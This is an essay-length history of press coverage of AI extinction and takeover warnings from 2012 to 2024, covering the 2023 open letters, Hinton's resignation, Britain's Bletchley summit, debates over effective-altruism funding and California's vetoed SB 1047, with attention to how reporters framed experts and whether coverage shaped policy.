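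From 2012 to 2016, an accurate story would have said that most researchers thought advanced AI was decades away and expected it to do more good than harm, but that many saw a small chance of disaster. Stories about Hawking's warning and Etzioni's poll both needed that context. It was equally wrong to imply that the field was terrified or to say that experts saw no threat.

By 2023, the number of researchers who counted as alarmed depended on the threshold used. On the general question, 58 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, 38 per cent gave it at least 10 per cent, and about one in ten gave it at least 25 per cent. Yet 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad. It was fair for reporters in these years to quote one worried researcher and one unworried researcher, though many researchers were partly both. The reassurance that advanced AI was too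 distant to matter had also become harder to defend, because the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task had moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year.

Since 2024, editors covering AI have had to decide separately how many of their articles should concern takeover and whom to quote in those articles. The 3 per cent in O'Donovan's survey suggests that most articles about AI should deal with something else. Grace's figures don't support treating the worried researchers as a fringe when choosing whom to quote.

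## The open letters and Geoffrey Hinton's resignation, 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, the following March. Within three months, an open letter, a resignation and a one-sentence statement had made the danger from AI a major news story again. This time the alarmed experts included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for their work on neural networks. Reporters could now quote eminent AI scientists, but many reporters still led with Musk or the heads of AI companies.

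### A call for a six-month pause

In late March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During the pause, the companies and outside experts would agree on safety rules, and independent experts would check that everyone followed them. The institute wanted governments to impose the pause if the companies would not. It did not want to stop AI research in general, and it cited human cloning as a technology that society had already restrained.

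The institute posed its concerns as four questions. The first two were about machine-made propaganda and the automation of jobs. The other two were about takeover, and concerned whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace them and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The institute had only hinted at danger in its 2015 letter, but a coder could count this one as alarm. Someone who cared only about propaganda or jobs might also have signed it, though, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of how many people feared takeover.

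Bengio and Stuart Russell both signed the letter. The Future of Life Institute put Bengio first when it announced the letter in its newsletter, and Mila, his institute in Montreal, published *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Journalists gave Musk more prominence. The Verge ran the headline "Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause", which the blog Joe.My.God. reproduced. Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023) was the text of the letter, but the South African site's headline presented Musk as the leading expert. Business Insider, which counted 1,125 signatories at the time, named Musk and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple.

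### A question at the White House

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Singularity Institute was now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), an essay for *Time* magazine, he argued that learning to control superhuman AI could take 30 years or more, and that people would have to succeed on the first try because a failure would kill everyone. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban.

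Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both documents at a White House briefing on 30 March. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he first asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as a thousand of "the world's smartest people" wanted. Jean-Pierre answered that a comprehensive process was under way. Doocy then said that an expert he did not name had predicted that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed. "It sounds crazy," he said. "But is it?" She again mentioned the comprehensive process. When he asked whether President Joe Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she said the administration was taking the matter "very seriously".

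Asher (2023) focused on the laughter in his report for The Independent, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*. He opened with it and the prediction of death, moved part of Jean-Pierre's sober first answer to the end of the exchange, and left out her assurance that the administration took the matter seriously. He wrote that Doocy's question concerned robots, which Doocy had not mentioned. He also made the open letter seem to come from Yudkowsky's institute, so readers could easily have attributed the prediction of certain death to everyone who had signed the call for a pause.

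Doocy had already made the warning easy to laugh at by quoting the prediction without the reasoning behind it. He also called Yudkowsky "an expert" without mentioning that Yudkowsky was far more certain of disaster than most of the AI researchers in Katja Grace's surveys.

People who worried about takeover disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, had helped them. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter expected the safety field to lose credibility with people who had been sympathetic. Another had tested the essay on four friends who did not work on AI. One friend found it hard to see why AI would want to kill everyone and another found the essay overwrought, but both favoured precautions. On LessWrong, one commenter complained that Yudkowsky had presented his own household's despair as "the insider conversation" when he was at the extreme end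 of informed opinion. Others disagreed about whether proposing a treaty backed by airstrikes amounted to a call for violence. These reactions come from a few people with strong views, so they show how safety researchers feared the essay would affect their reputation, not how it did.

### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton signed neither the pause letter nor a similar warning that 19 current and former leaders of AAAI published several days later. On 1 May Cade Metz reported in *The New York Times* that Hinton had resigned from Google, where he had worked for more than a decade, so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Hinton had once expected machines to become smarter than people in 30 to 50 years or more. He no longer thought so, because he had come to believe that the newest systems might work better than a brain in some respects.

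Metz described Hinton's path as one from "groundbreaker to doomsayer", but he reported takeover third among Hinton's worries. Hinton's immediate concern was a flood of false pictures and text, his next was jobs, and his fear for humanity was about what might happen "down the road". He explained this fear briefly, saying that AI systems often learn unexpected behaviour from their data and that people were starting to let them run the code they generated. He thought companies should not build larger systems until they understood whether they could control them. Metz balanced this with one sentence saying that many other experts, including many of Hinton's students and colleagues, considered the threat hypothetical, but he named none of them.

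The article also blurred the difference between machines escaping human control and people misusing AI. Metz followed a sentence about a possible risk to humanity with Hinton's remark that it was hard to stop "bad actors from using it for bad things". Fortune (2023) put that quotation near the top of its story and reported that Hinton regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse AI. Someone who read only the beginning of that story would have learned that a founder of the field was frightened, but not that he feared losing control of the machines.

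Hinton objected to how Metz had presented his reasons for leaving. In a tweet that Hypebeast reproduced in *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023), he wrote that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He said he had wanted to discuss the dangers without considering how his words affected the company, which he thought had "acted very responsibly". Metz had not written that Hinton left to attack Google, and had reported his view that Google was a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year. But Metz had also written that Hinton did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned, so the inference was easy to draw. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle included Hinton's correction in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).

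### Twenty-two words

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a 22-word statement. The signatories wanted the world to treat the prevention of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not explain how AI might cause extinction, how likely that was or what anyone should do about it. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, wanted a text that people could sign even if they disagreed about the dangers and the remedies. Martin Rees, the astronomer who co-founded Cambridge's centre on existential risk, signed it. Days later, The Independent quoted him as saying that AI posed a "pandemic-scale threat" but would not wipe out humanity.

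The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, gave scientists prominence in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The headline began "Top AI Scientists Warn", and the first names in the text were Hinton and Bengio. The headline also put the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War", which was a stronger claim than the statement itself made. The signatories had said that the two dangers deserved similar priority, but did not say they were equally large.

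Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, wrote in *The New York Times* that industry leaders were warning about the technology they were building. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* and the Associated Press's *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023) instead called the signatories experts. Zahn (2023), in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* for the American network ABC News, did not mention scientists in his opening sentence.

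| | Who is warning, in the headline | Who is warning, in the opening | First signatories named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | "Top AI Scientists" | "Distinguished AI scientists" and leaders of AI labs | Hinton, Bengio |
| Roose, *New York Times* | "Industry Leaders" | "industry leaders" | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |
| BBC | "experts" | "experts", including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |
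| Associated Press | "experts" | "Scientists and tech industry leaders" | Altman, Hinton (in a later version) |
| Zahn, ABC News | "AI leaders" | "business leaders and public figures" | Altman |

All four news organisations named Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, first. Two of them next named Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Altman was an obvious choice, since his company made ChatGPT and he had testified before the US Senate two weeks earlier. The Associated Press gave industry more prominence in its story during the day. By the time the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran the story as *AI raises risk of extinction, experts say*, the opening sentence mentioned executives at Microsoft and Google.

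The *Times*'s wording also spread. The Daily Beast's *AI Industry Leaders Issue Stark Warning on ‘Risk of Extinction’* cited the newspaper and used the same label. In Australia, Vincent wrote in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the world's biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison". That was untrue, because neither Meta's leaders nor LeCun, who led its AI research, had signed. *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction* (2023), from the British radio station LBC, used a label that suited both groups, counting "the pioneers who developed it" among the experts.

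"Industry Leaders" accurately described the best-known signatories but left out many others. Stancil (2023), in *Experts Urge Action to Mitigate ‘Risk of Extinction from AI’*, counted 80 AI scientists and more than 200 other notable figures on the first day. But Roose had good reason to choose the phrase, because AI scientists had been warning about the risk for years, while the heads of three leading companies had not done so together before. Hendrycks described the statement to him as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. The center's press release also listed the chief executives first among the notable signatories.

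Attributing the warning to tech executives gave it more weight, because executives rarely suggest that their own products might kill everyone. It also gave readers a reason to distrust the warning, since executives usually have something to sell. Popular Science drew on that distrust in its headline, "Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype". The magazine could not have dismissed the warning as Big Tech's so easily if reporters had presented it as the work of 80 AI scientists.

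Few of these stories explained how AI might cause extinction. MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) told readers that the experts wanted limits so that AI models would not "take control over humans". This fairly described what many signatories believed, but the statement mentioned neither limits nor a takeover.

### How editors treated the warning

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published only a short article on the statement and the differing views of it. The magazine might have been expected to give the statement more space than any other publication. Veterans of the atomic bomb project founded it in 1945, and its editor, John Mecklin, had said that it covered existential issues first because otherwise there would be no civilisation left to deal with the rest.

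In the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Q&A* (2023), Mecklin said he thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take AI's possible harms seriously. But the experts who set the *Bulletin*'s Doomsday Clock, its annual estimate of how close the world is to catastrophe, had discussed "significant differences of opinion" among scientists about whether superintelligence would arrive and how soon. The *Bulletin* had always published conflicting views, he said, and its chief executive had co-written a *Newsweek* article calling AI the nuclear bomb of the 21st century.

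Jon Allsop, who introduced the interview, drew a bolder conclusion from the same disagreement, arguing that if experts were debating whether AI was an existential threat, journalists might have to get used to covering it as an existential question. The two positions are compatible, since editors can take a question seriously without endorsing an answer. CNN's media reporter, Darcy (2023), went further the day after the statement in *Experts are warning AI could lead to human extinction*, whose headline also asked whether people were giving the danger enough weight.

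*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, examined how British newspapers covered the subject in the six months after ChatGPT's release. A database search returned 423 articles, of which 196 were relevant. Most of those mentioned existential risk only in passing. Horváthová chose five for discourse analysis, a close reading of word choice and of whose interests a text serves.

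She found that journalists in these five articles typically quoted an influential person on the danger and then moved on to other topics, such as jobs or competition with China. They wrote little about how a catastrophe might happen and tended to treat academics and executives as one group of experts. All their sources were men from the global north.

Horváthová was open about her left-wing politics and her opposition to talk of distant dangers, which had led her to choose the topic. Her observations about sources are easy to check against the articles, but her conclusion that British news media sensationalised the risk is much less secure because five articles cannot represent 196. The five included a *Daily Mail* feature on whether people were creating a monster, but also a *Guardian* essay against the idea of an AI apocalypse. She also counted discussions of autonomous weapons as existential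 risk, so even the 196 articles cover more than takeover.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics objected that the warnings distracted from harm AI was already doing. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI, had founded the Distributed AI Research Institute to study such harm. Dylan Baker, an engineer there, told Popular Science that the May statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker listed biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and the damage computing does to the climate as neglected harms. Gebru particularly objected to hearing about AI with a will of its own from people who had "poured billions of dollars into these companies".

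Gebru had a personal reason to object to the pause letter. Its first footnote cited one of her papers as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. She had written the paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and two colleagues, and they had in fact argued that language models string words together without understanding them. Gebru's institute responded to the letter that the harms of "so-called AI" came from the people and companies that deployed it, and called for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices.

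The BBC quoted a milder version of the argument from the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in a story that the blog Pediapie reposted. He said AI was "nowhere near capable enough" for such disasters and that talk of them had therefore distracted people from near-term harms. He was right about the systems of 2023, but the statement's supporters were worried about later ones.

Hendrycks replied that societies can deal with several risks at once. In his press release he called it crucial to address the harm that AI was already causing, and he told Popular Science that it would be as reckless to ignore present harms as to attend only to them. In Australia he told Vincent that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The pause letter supports his argument, since the institute had asked for rules on watermarks, liability and auditing that would also help with fraud and misinformation.

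Neither side had measured whether attention to extinction reduced attention to other issues, though researchers later tested this in experiments. Horváthová shared the critics' concern, but several of the articles she read used existential risk mainly to introduce other issues, such as jobs and disinformation, which fits the critics' argument poorly. Her sample is too small to settle the question, but it suggests that a frightening quotation can bring readers to an article about ordinary harms.

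### Andrew Ng and the missing mechanism

Andrew Ng had earlier compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A week after the May statement, he wrote in *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), a letter to readers of his newsletter, that he respected Hinton and Bengio but could not see how AI could lead to human extinction. He cited the Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning, who believed that a "large, quiet majority" of the AI community did not share the alarm and thought the risks could be managed. Manning was partly right. Most researchers in Grace's survey that October were optimistic on balance, but many of them still saw a substantial chance of disaster.

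Ng's difficulty was understandable, because neither the statement nor most news stories explained how a catastrophe would happen. Roose noted that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining" this. The BBC chose four scenarios from the Center for AI Safety to summarise: weapons, misinformation, the concentration of power and "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on machines. The first three involve people using AI against other people. Only enfeeblement resembles takeover, and it is closer to the passage that alarmed Bill Joy in 2000 than to the argument about misaligned goals.

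The pause letter's footnotes did, however, list works that set out that argument at length, including books by Bostrom and Russell. Ng discussed only one mechanism, a machine launching nuclear weapons by itself, and dismissed it because no nuclear power had publicly considered allowing it. Safety researchers would answer that a capable system might gain power that nobody had decided to give it. Still, Ng acknowledged that he might be missing something and promised to consult people who thought the risk was real.

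The statement's vagueness is also a fair reason for doubt. If hundreds of experts agree on a danger but not on how it would arise, they may share a mood rather than evidence. Or each may see a different route to the same result, in which case the total risk is larger than any one of them thinks. The statement is only 22 words long, and readers can't tell from it which explanation is right.

### The charge of regulatory capture

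Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Altman had told the Senate that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and he supported licences for companies that make the most advanced models. Critics suspected that large companies wanted licences because smaller competitors would struggle to get them. In a letter to the *Financial Times* later that year, Lewis Liu accused AI companies of shouting "fire" in an empty theatre and then turning up with the fire engine.

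Others saw the warnings as a diversion. Ng suspected that regulators busy with imaginary disasters would have less time for the laws on privacy, transparency and competition that would cost technology companies money. Bender compared the executives to villains in the cartoon *Scooby-Doo* who use a fake monster to hide what they are doing. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff told Popular Science that most of the signatories meant well, but wrote in an essay that they were in effect shouting "hold me back!" as a form of bluffing.

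The executives' behaviour partly supports the charge. According to Roose, few people at the leading AI companies had signed the letter calling for a pause, which would have delayed their next products. Their chief executives did sign the May statement, which did not commit them to any action. They could reply that a company that paused alone would only fall behind less careful rivals, and that this was why they wanted governments to act.

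Commercial interest does not explain why the scientists signed, however. Hinton had left his job at Google before he signed, and Bengio and Russell were university professors. Commercial interest does not always lead companies to raise alarm, either. Meta was also building advanced AI, but its leaders did not sign the statement, and its chief AI scientist was the best-known expert offering reassurance. Reporters who presented the statement as a warning from industry made the suspicion of commercial motives seem to apply to everyone who had signed it.

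### What had changed since 2015

In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) traced the subject through about 200 British newspaper articles published since 2007. The main names were Rees, Hawking, Bostrom and Musk between 2012 and 2015, and Hinton and Altman in 2023. Nerlich searched for the phrase "existential risk", so she missed articles that described takeover in other words, but the change matches what happened elsewhere.

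Critics could no longer say that those raising the alarm did not understand AI. Ng compared the new fears with those that Musk, Gates and Hawking had set off earlier, but conceded that the new ones had "buy-in from prominent scientists". Those scientists included Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel that doubted large-scale loss of control in 2009. Both signed the statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

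Readers had changed too, because many of them had used ChatGPT. In 2014 reporters had used pictures of the Terminator to illustrate a machine that might surpass people. When the Associated Press wrote in 2023 that chatbots had intensified worries about AI "outsmarting humans and running wild", readers could open one and judge for themselves. A chatbot's fluent essays made it easier to believe that a machine could become more capable than people, while its confident mistakes made Narayanan's doubts more believable. Readers could learn little from either about whether people could control later systems.

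## Britain's 2023 summit and California's 2024 bill

On 29 March 2023 the British government published a white paper that called it "premature" to regulate models such as those behind ChatGPT. Ten weeks later it announced the first international summit on AI safety. Newspapers had carried warnings of human extinction in between, which may have influenced the government's change in priorities. In California, the governor still vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI in September 2024, after more than a year of similar coverage.

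### What would show that coverage mattered

If news coverage influenced a government's policy, the policy should have changed after the coverage appeared and in the direction it suggested. Timing alone proves little. Officials' references to news stories are better evidence, although politicians sometimes cite the news to justify what they had already decided.

There should also be a plausible way for the news to have affected the policy. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites evidence that coverage influences public opinion, especially about new technologies that people have little experience of. A minister may then act to calm anxious voters. A minister might also learn from a newspaper about a danger that no adviser had mentioned.

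The hardest task is ruling out other causes, such as private briefings, lobbying and new products. One useful clue would be something that could only have come from the news, such as an official repeating a reporter's mistake.

### From white paper to summit

| 2023 | In the news | In government |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Open letter calls for a six-month pause | White paper leaves AI to existing regulators |
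| April | Coverage of the letter continues | £100 million goes to a taskforce on AI models |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google | |
| 24 May | | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of three AI companies |
| 30 May | Statement on the risk of extinction | Sunak says the government is "looking very carefully" at it |
| 7 June | | Sunak announces the summit |
| 18 June | | The taskforce gets a new chair and a focus on safety |
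| 26 October to 2 November | Coverage of the summit | Sunak announces a safety institute and hosts the summit |

The UK Government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) already listed "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" among the unlikely dangers that officials would monitor. CSER, Cambridge's centre on existential risk, noted this with approval. The pause letter had come out only a week before the white paper, so it is unlikely to have prompted the mention. Officials therefore knew about the danger before that spring's coverage, and afterwards they changed the priority they gave it.

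In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) trace the idea of an AI summit to a House of Lords committee that wanted a global meeting on the ethics of AI in London by the end of 2019. The committee thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligence. Sunak took up a similar plan in 2023 but included the risk of superintelligence.

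Two accounts place the plan for the summit before the extinction statement of 30 May, so the statement cannot have inspired it. On 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement, published in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning, while Ritchie and colleagues write that the executives argued that Britain could lead one.

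TIME's sources also recalled that Sunak asked the three men why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The declaration did not become public until the following week, so either Sunak had learned of it privately rather than from the press, or the sources confused two conversations.

The pause letter and Hinton's resignation came early enough to influence the summit. Damian Collins, a Conservative member of Parliament, cited the letter in a Commons debate to argue that companies should have to show their systems were safe. The government also chose the investor Ian Hogarth, who had signed the letter, to lead its AI taskforce. In April, Hogarth had written an essay for the *Financial Times* urging people to slow the race to build superhuman AI. The essay may have helped him get the job, but the government praised his annual reports on AI and his business experience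 in its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, which mentioned neither the letter nor the essay.

### Sunak's own explanations

Sunak came closest to citing news coverage on the day of the extinction statement. "People will be concerned by the reports that AI poses an existential risk," he told broadcasters, adding that he wanted them to feel reassured, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. This fits the idea that coverage influenced politicians through voters, since he described the reports as worrying the public rather than himself.

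The UK Government's summit announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned a warning that "dozens of leading experts" had issued the week before. In Washington the same week, Sunak told Sky News that AI's creators had talked about risks "on a scale" with nuclear war and pandemics, The Independent reported. That went further than the experts' statement, but he could have taken the mistake from the organisers' press release as easily as from the news. His emphasis on "the creators themselves" is closer to the news stories' focus on executives than to the press release, but he had also just met three of the creators.

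Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted the extinction statement in full on 26 October. He said that extinction was not a risk people needed to lose sleep over, and that some experts thought it would never happen. Most stories in May had conveyed less of that disagreement. Sunak thought leaders had a duty to act because so many of the biggest developers were warning about their own technology, which was also why critics had distrusted the statement.

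### Private warnings and other causes

British officials had heard such warnings well before 2023. A former Downing Street adviser, an outsider recruited by Boris Johnson's aide Dominic Cummings, described them in The Spectator's *Mind games* (2023). Researchers at AI companies had told the adviser's team that they were much closer to superintelligence than anyone was saying in public, and some were frightened. The adviser said these fears led to the summit.

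TIME reported that Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, helped design the taskforce in spring 2023. ChatGPT had by then reached 100 million users, which would have brought AI to any prime minister's attention. Sunak may also have wanted a cause of his own after inheriting a weak economy and a divided party.

The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells wrote on the media-law blog Inforrm that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) recalled that policymakers were "in a state of panic" when he announced the summit. Both accounts fit the dates, but neither separates the experts' claims from the coverage of them, which is hard to do because the same people were talking to reporters and to ministers. McKelvey, Redden and colleagues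 (2024), in *(Un)Stable Diffusions*, found that the pause letter framed months of coverage, and they regard such publicity as a way to steer policy.

The most likely explanation is that private contacts supplied most of the plan, while the coverage gave Sunak a public reason to announce it quickly and make safety its theme. Nothing he or his officials said shows that he would have acted differently without the coverage.

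### What Bletchley produced

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. The 29 signatories of its declaration included the United States, China and the European Union. They agreed that the most advanced AI posed particular risks, for example in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that countries should study them together. The meeting also set up the expert panel behind the *International AI Safety Report*.

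On the second day Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described a remit ranging from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely". This was an unusually clear case of the concern entering policy, because a state body with £100 million was now testing for loss of control, which the White House had set aside as a distant concern seven years earlier.

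However, the institute had no power over the companies. Officials asked them for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and dropped the request when the companies objected. Sunak refused to "rush to regulate", and Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, complained that voluntary promises were not good enough. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced them by July 2025, when Kyle was technology secretary.

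Gill, writing for the British think tank Institute for Government in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, thought Sunak could justifiably claim some successes. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, called the summit a substantive contribution but noted the controversy over how much attention it gave to long-term risks.

### Stories about doomers and donors

By then some reporters were investigating the people behind the policy. In September 2023 Laurie Clarke wrote "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans" for Politico. The next month, Byline Times warned of "the Spectre of Effective Altruism" and of private interests on Hogarth's taskforce in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do good using evidence and calculation, and many of its supporters prioritise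 preventing human extinction. When the government appointed Hogarth, it had said he would sell his personal holdings in companies building large AI models.

In the most detailed investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism, gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow on their staff.

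Bordelon also listed financial and personal ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, one Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board, and another was married to its president. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would steer lawmakers towards licensing rules that only the largest companies could meet, and away from the problems of bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy at the White House, called the concern about catastrophe "speculative science fiction".

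Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, responded that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or select applicants for their views on long-term risk. Bordelon found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes but also promised ideological diversity. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. The think tank RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, said funders could not influence its conclusions.

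Bordelon's article is good evidence of who paid whom but weaker evidence of influence. The aides who answered him said that senior staff supervised the fellows, and one fellow had worked mostly on a law about computer chips. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licences, which makes it less likely that the network was working for the company. Congress did not adopt the licensing plan, so "took over Washington" was an exaggeration.

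Later versions of the story were less careful. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Fortune* four days later that the organisation was "covertly" wielding influence. Bordelon had quoted critics who thought the funding was partly hidden, but he had found many of the fellows' placements on Horizon's own website. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a later Politico story, called the fellows' movement "a small army" that some observers considered a cult. By March 2024 The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* was describing "new age ideologues" who believed that AI would become conscious and wipe out humanity. Readers thus learned to distrust a belief about consciousness that most safety researchers do not hold.

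The charge persisted into the next administration. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* retold the Horizon story in 2025. David Sacks, President Donald Trump's adviser on AI, attacked a "doomer industrial complex". Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view that AI posed unprecedented risks.

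If donors and advisers shaped the policy in private, as the critics argued, then newspaper coverage had less influence on it. But one of those donors, Open Philanthropy, had also helped to create the news by giving $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety some months before the center organised the extinction statement.

### What SB 1047 required

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill SB 1047. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors and report dangerous incidents. They would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent "unreasonable risks of causing or materially enabling critical harms", as quoted in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*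 (2025). The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules.

California's bill defined critical harms as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Most of its examples involved people misusing AI to make weapons or attack infrastructure. The example closest to takeover was a model that caused such harm with little human oversight, through acts that would be crimes if a person committed them. The requirement for a shutdown switch also addressed loss of control. But the public argument was largely about extinction. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that the bill rested on an illusory existential risk. Someone who thought takeover impossible could still have supported the bill's rules on weapons and cyberattacks.

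### Godfathers and a godmother

The dispute over California's bill fitted neither of the descriptions journalists often give of disputes over regulation, industry against government or left against right. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists leading voices on each side and observes that they did not divide along traditional lines. Elon Musk and Hollywood actors supported the bill, while Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House, and London Breed, San Francisco's mayor, opposed it.

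The list wrongly includes OpenAI among the supporters. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, fifteen months after Altman had told the Senate that regulation was essential. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has criticized him for the reversal. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and after Wiener had made many of them, it said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Most of the large companies opposed the bill, which counts against the view that AI companies raised the alarm to obtain rules that suited them.

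Famous scientists took both sides on the California bill. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote in favour of it, and *Time* introduced them as renowned experts. LeCun and Andrew Ng opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image collection had made the 2012 breakthrough in deep learning possible. *Fortune* ran an opinion article by Li under a headline that called her the "godmother of AI", much as Hinton was usually called the godfather. Readers could learn from such titles that both camps were eminent, but not what they disagreed about.

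Li's objections were mostly practical, and someone who feared takeover could still accept them. She argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and that its shutdown rule would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to modify, which would hurt universities and small firms. Supporters answered that the bill covered only the most expensive models and exempted many of the smaller ones built from them.

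Experts on both sides had financial interests that a short label left out. Li had founded a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill. Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill. He had also helped found a company that tested AI for safety and might have gained customers if the bill became law. He gave up his stake after critics pointed this out.

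### The governor's veto

Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied the same strict rules whether or not a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI could do.

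These reasons do not offer reassurance about takeover. But earlier that month, Newsom had contrasted AI's demonstrable risks with its hypothetical ones and said that he could not solve everything, which suggests that he gave the distant dangers less weight. He had also heard from technology companies, investors and members of Congress from his own party. On the day of the veto, he announced that Li would help advise the state on new safeguards. The announcement shows that he trusted Li, but it is little evidence of whether he had followed the news coverage.

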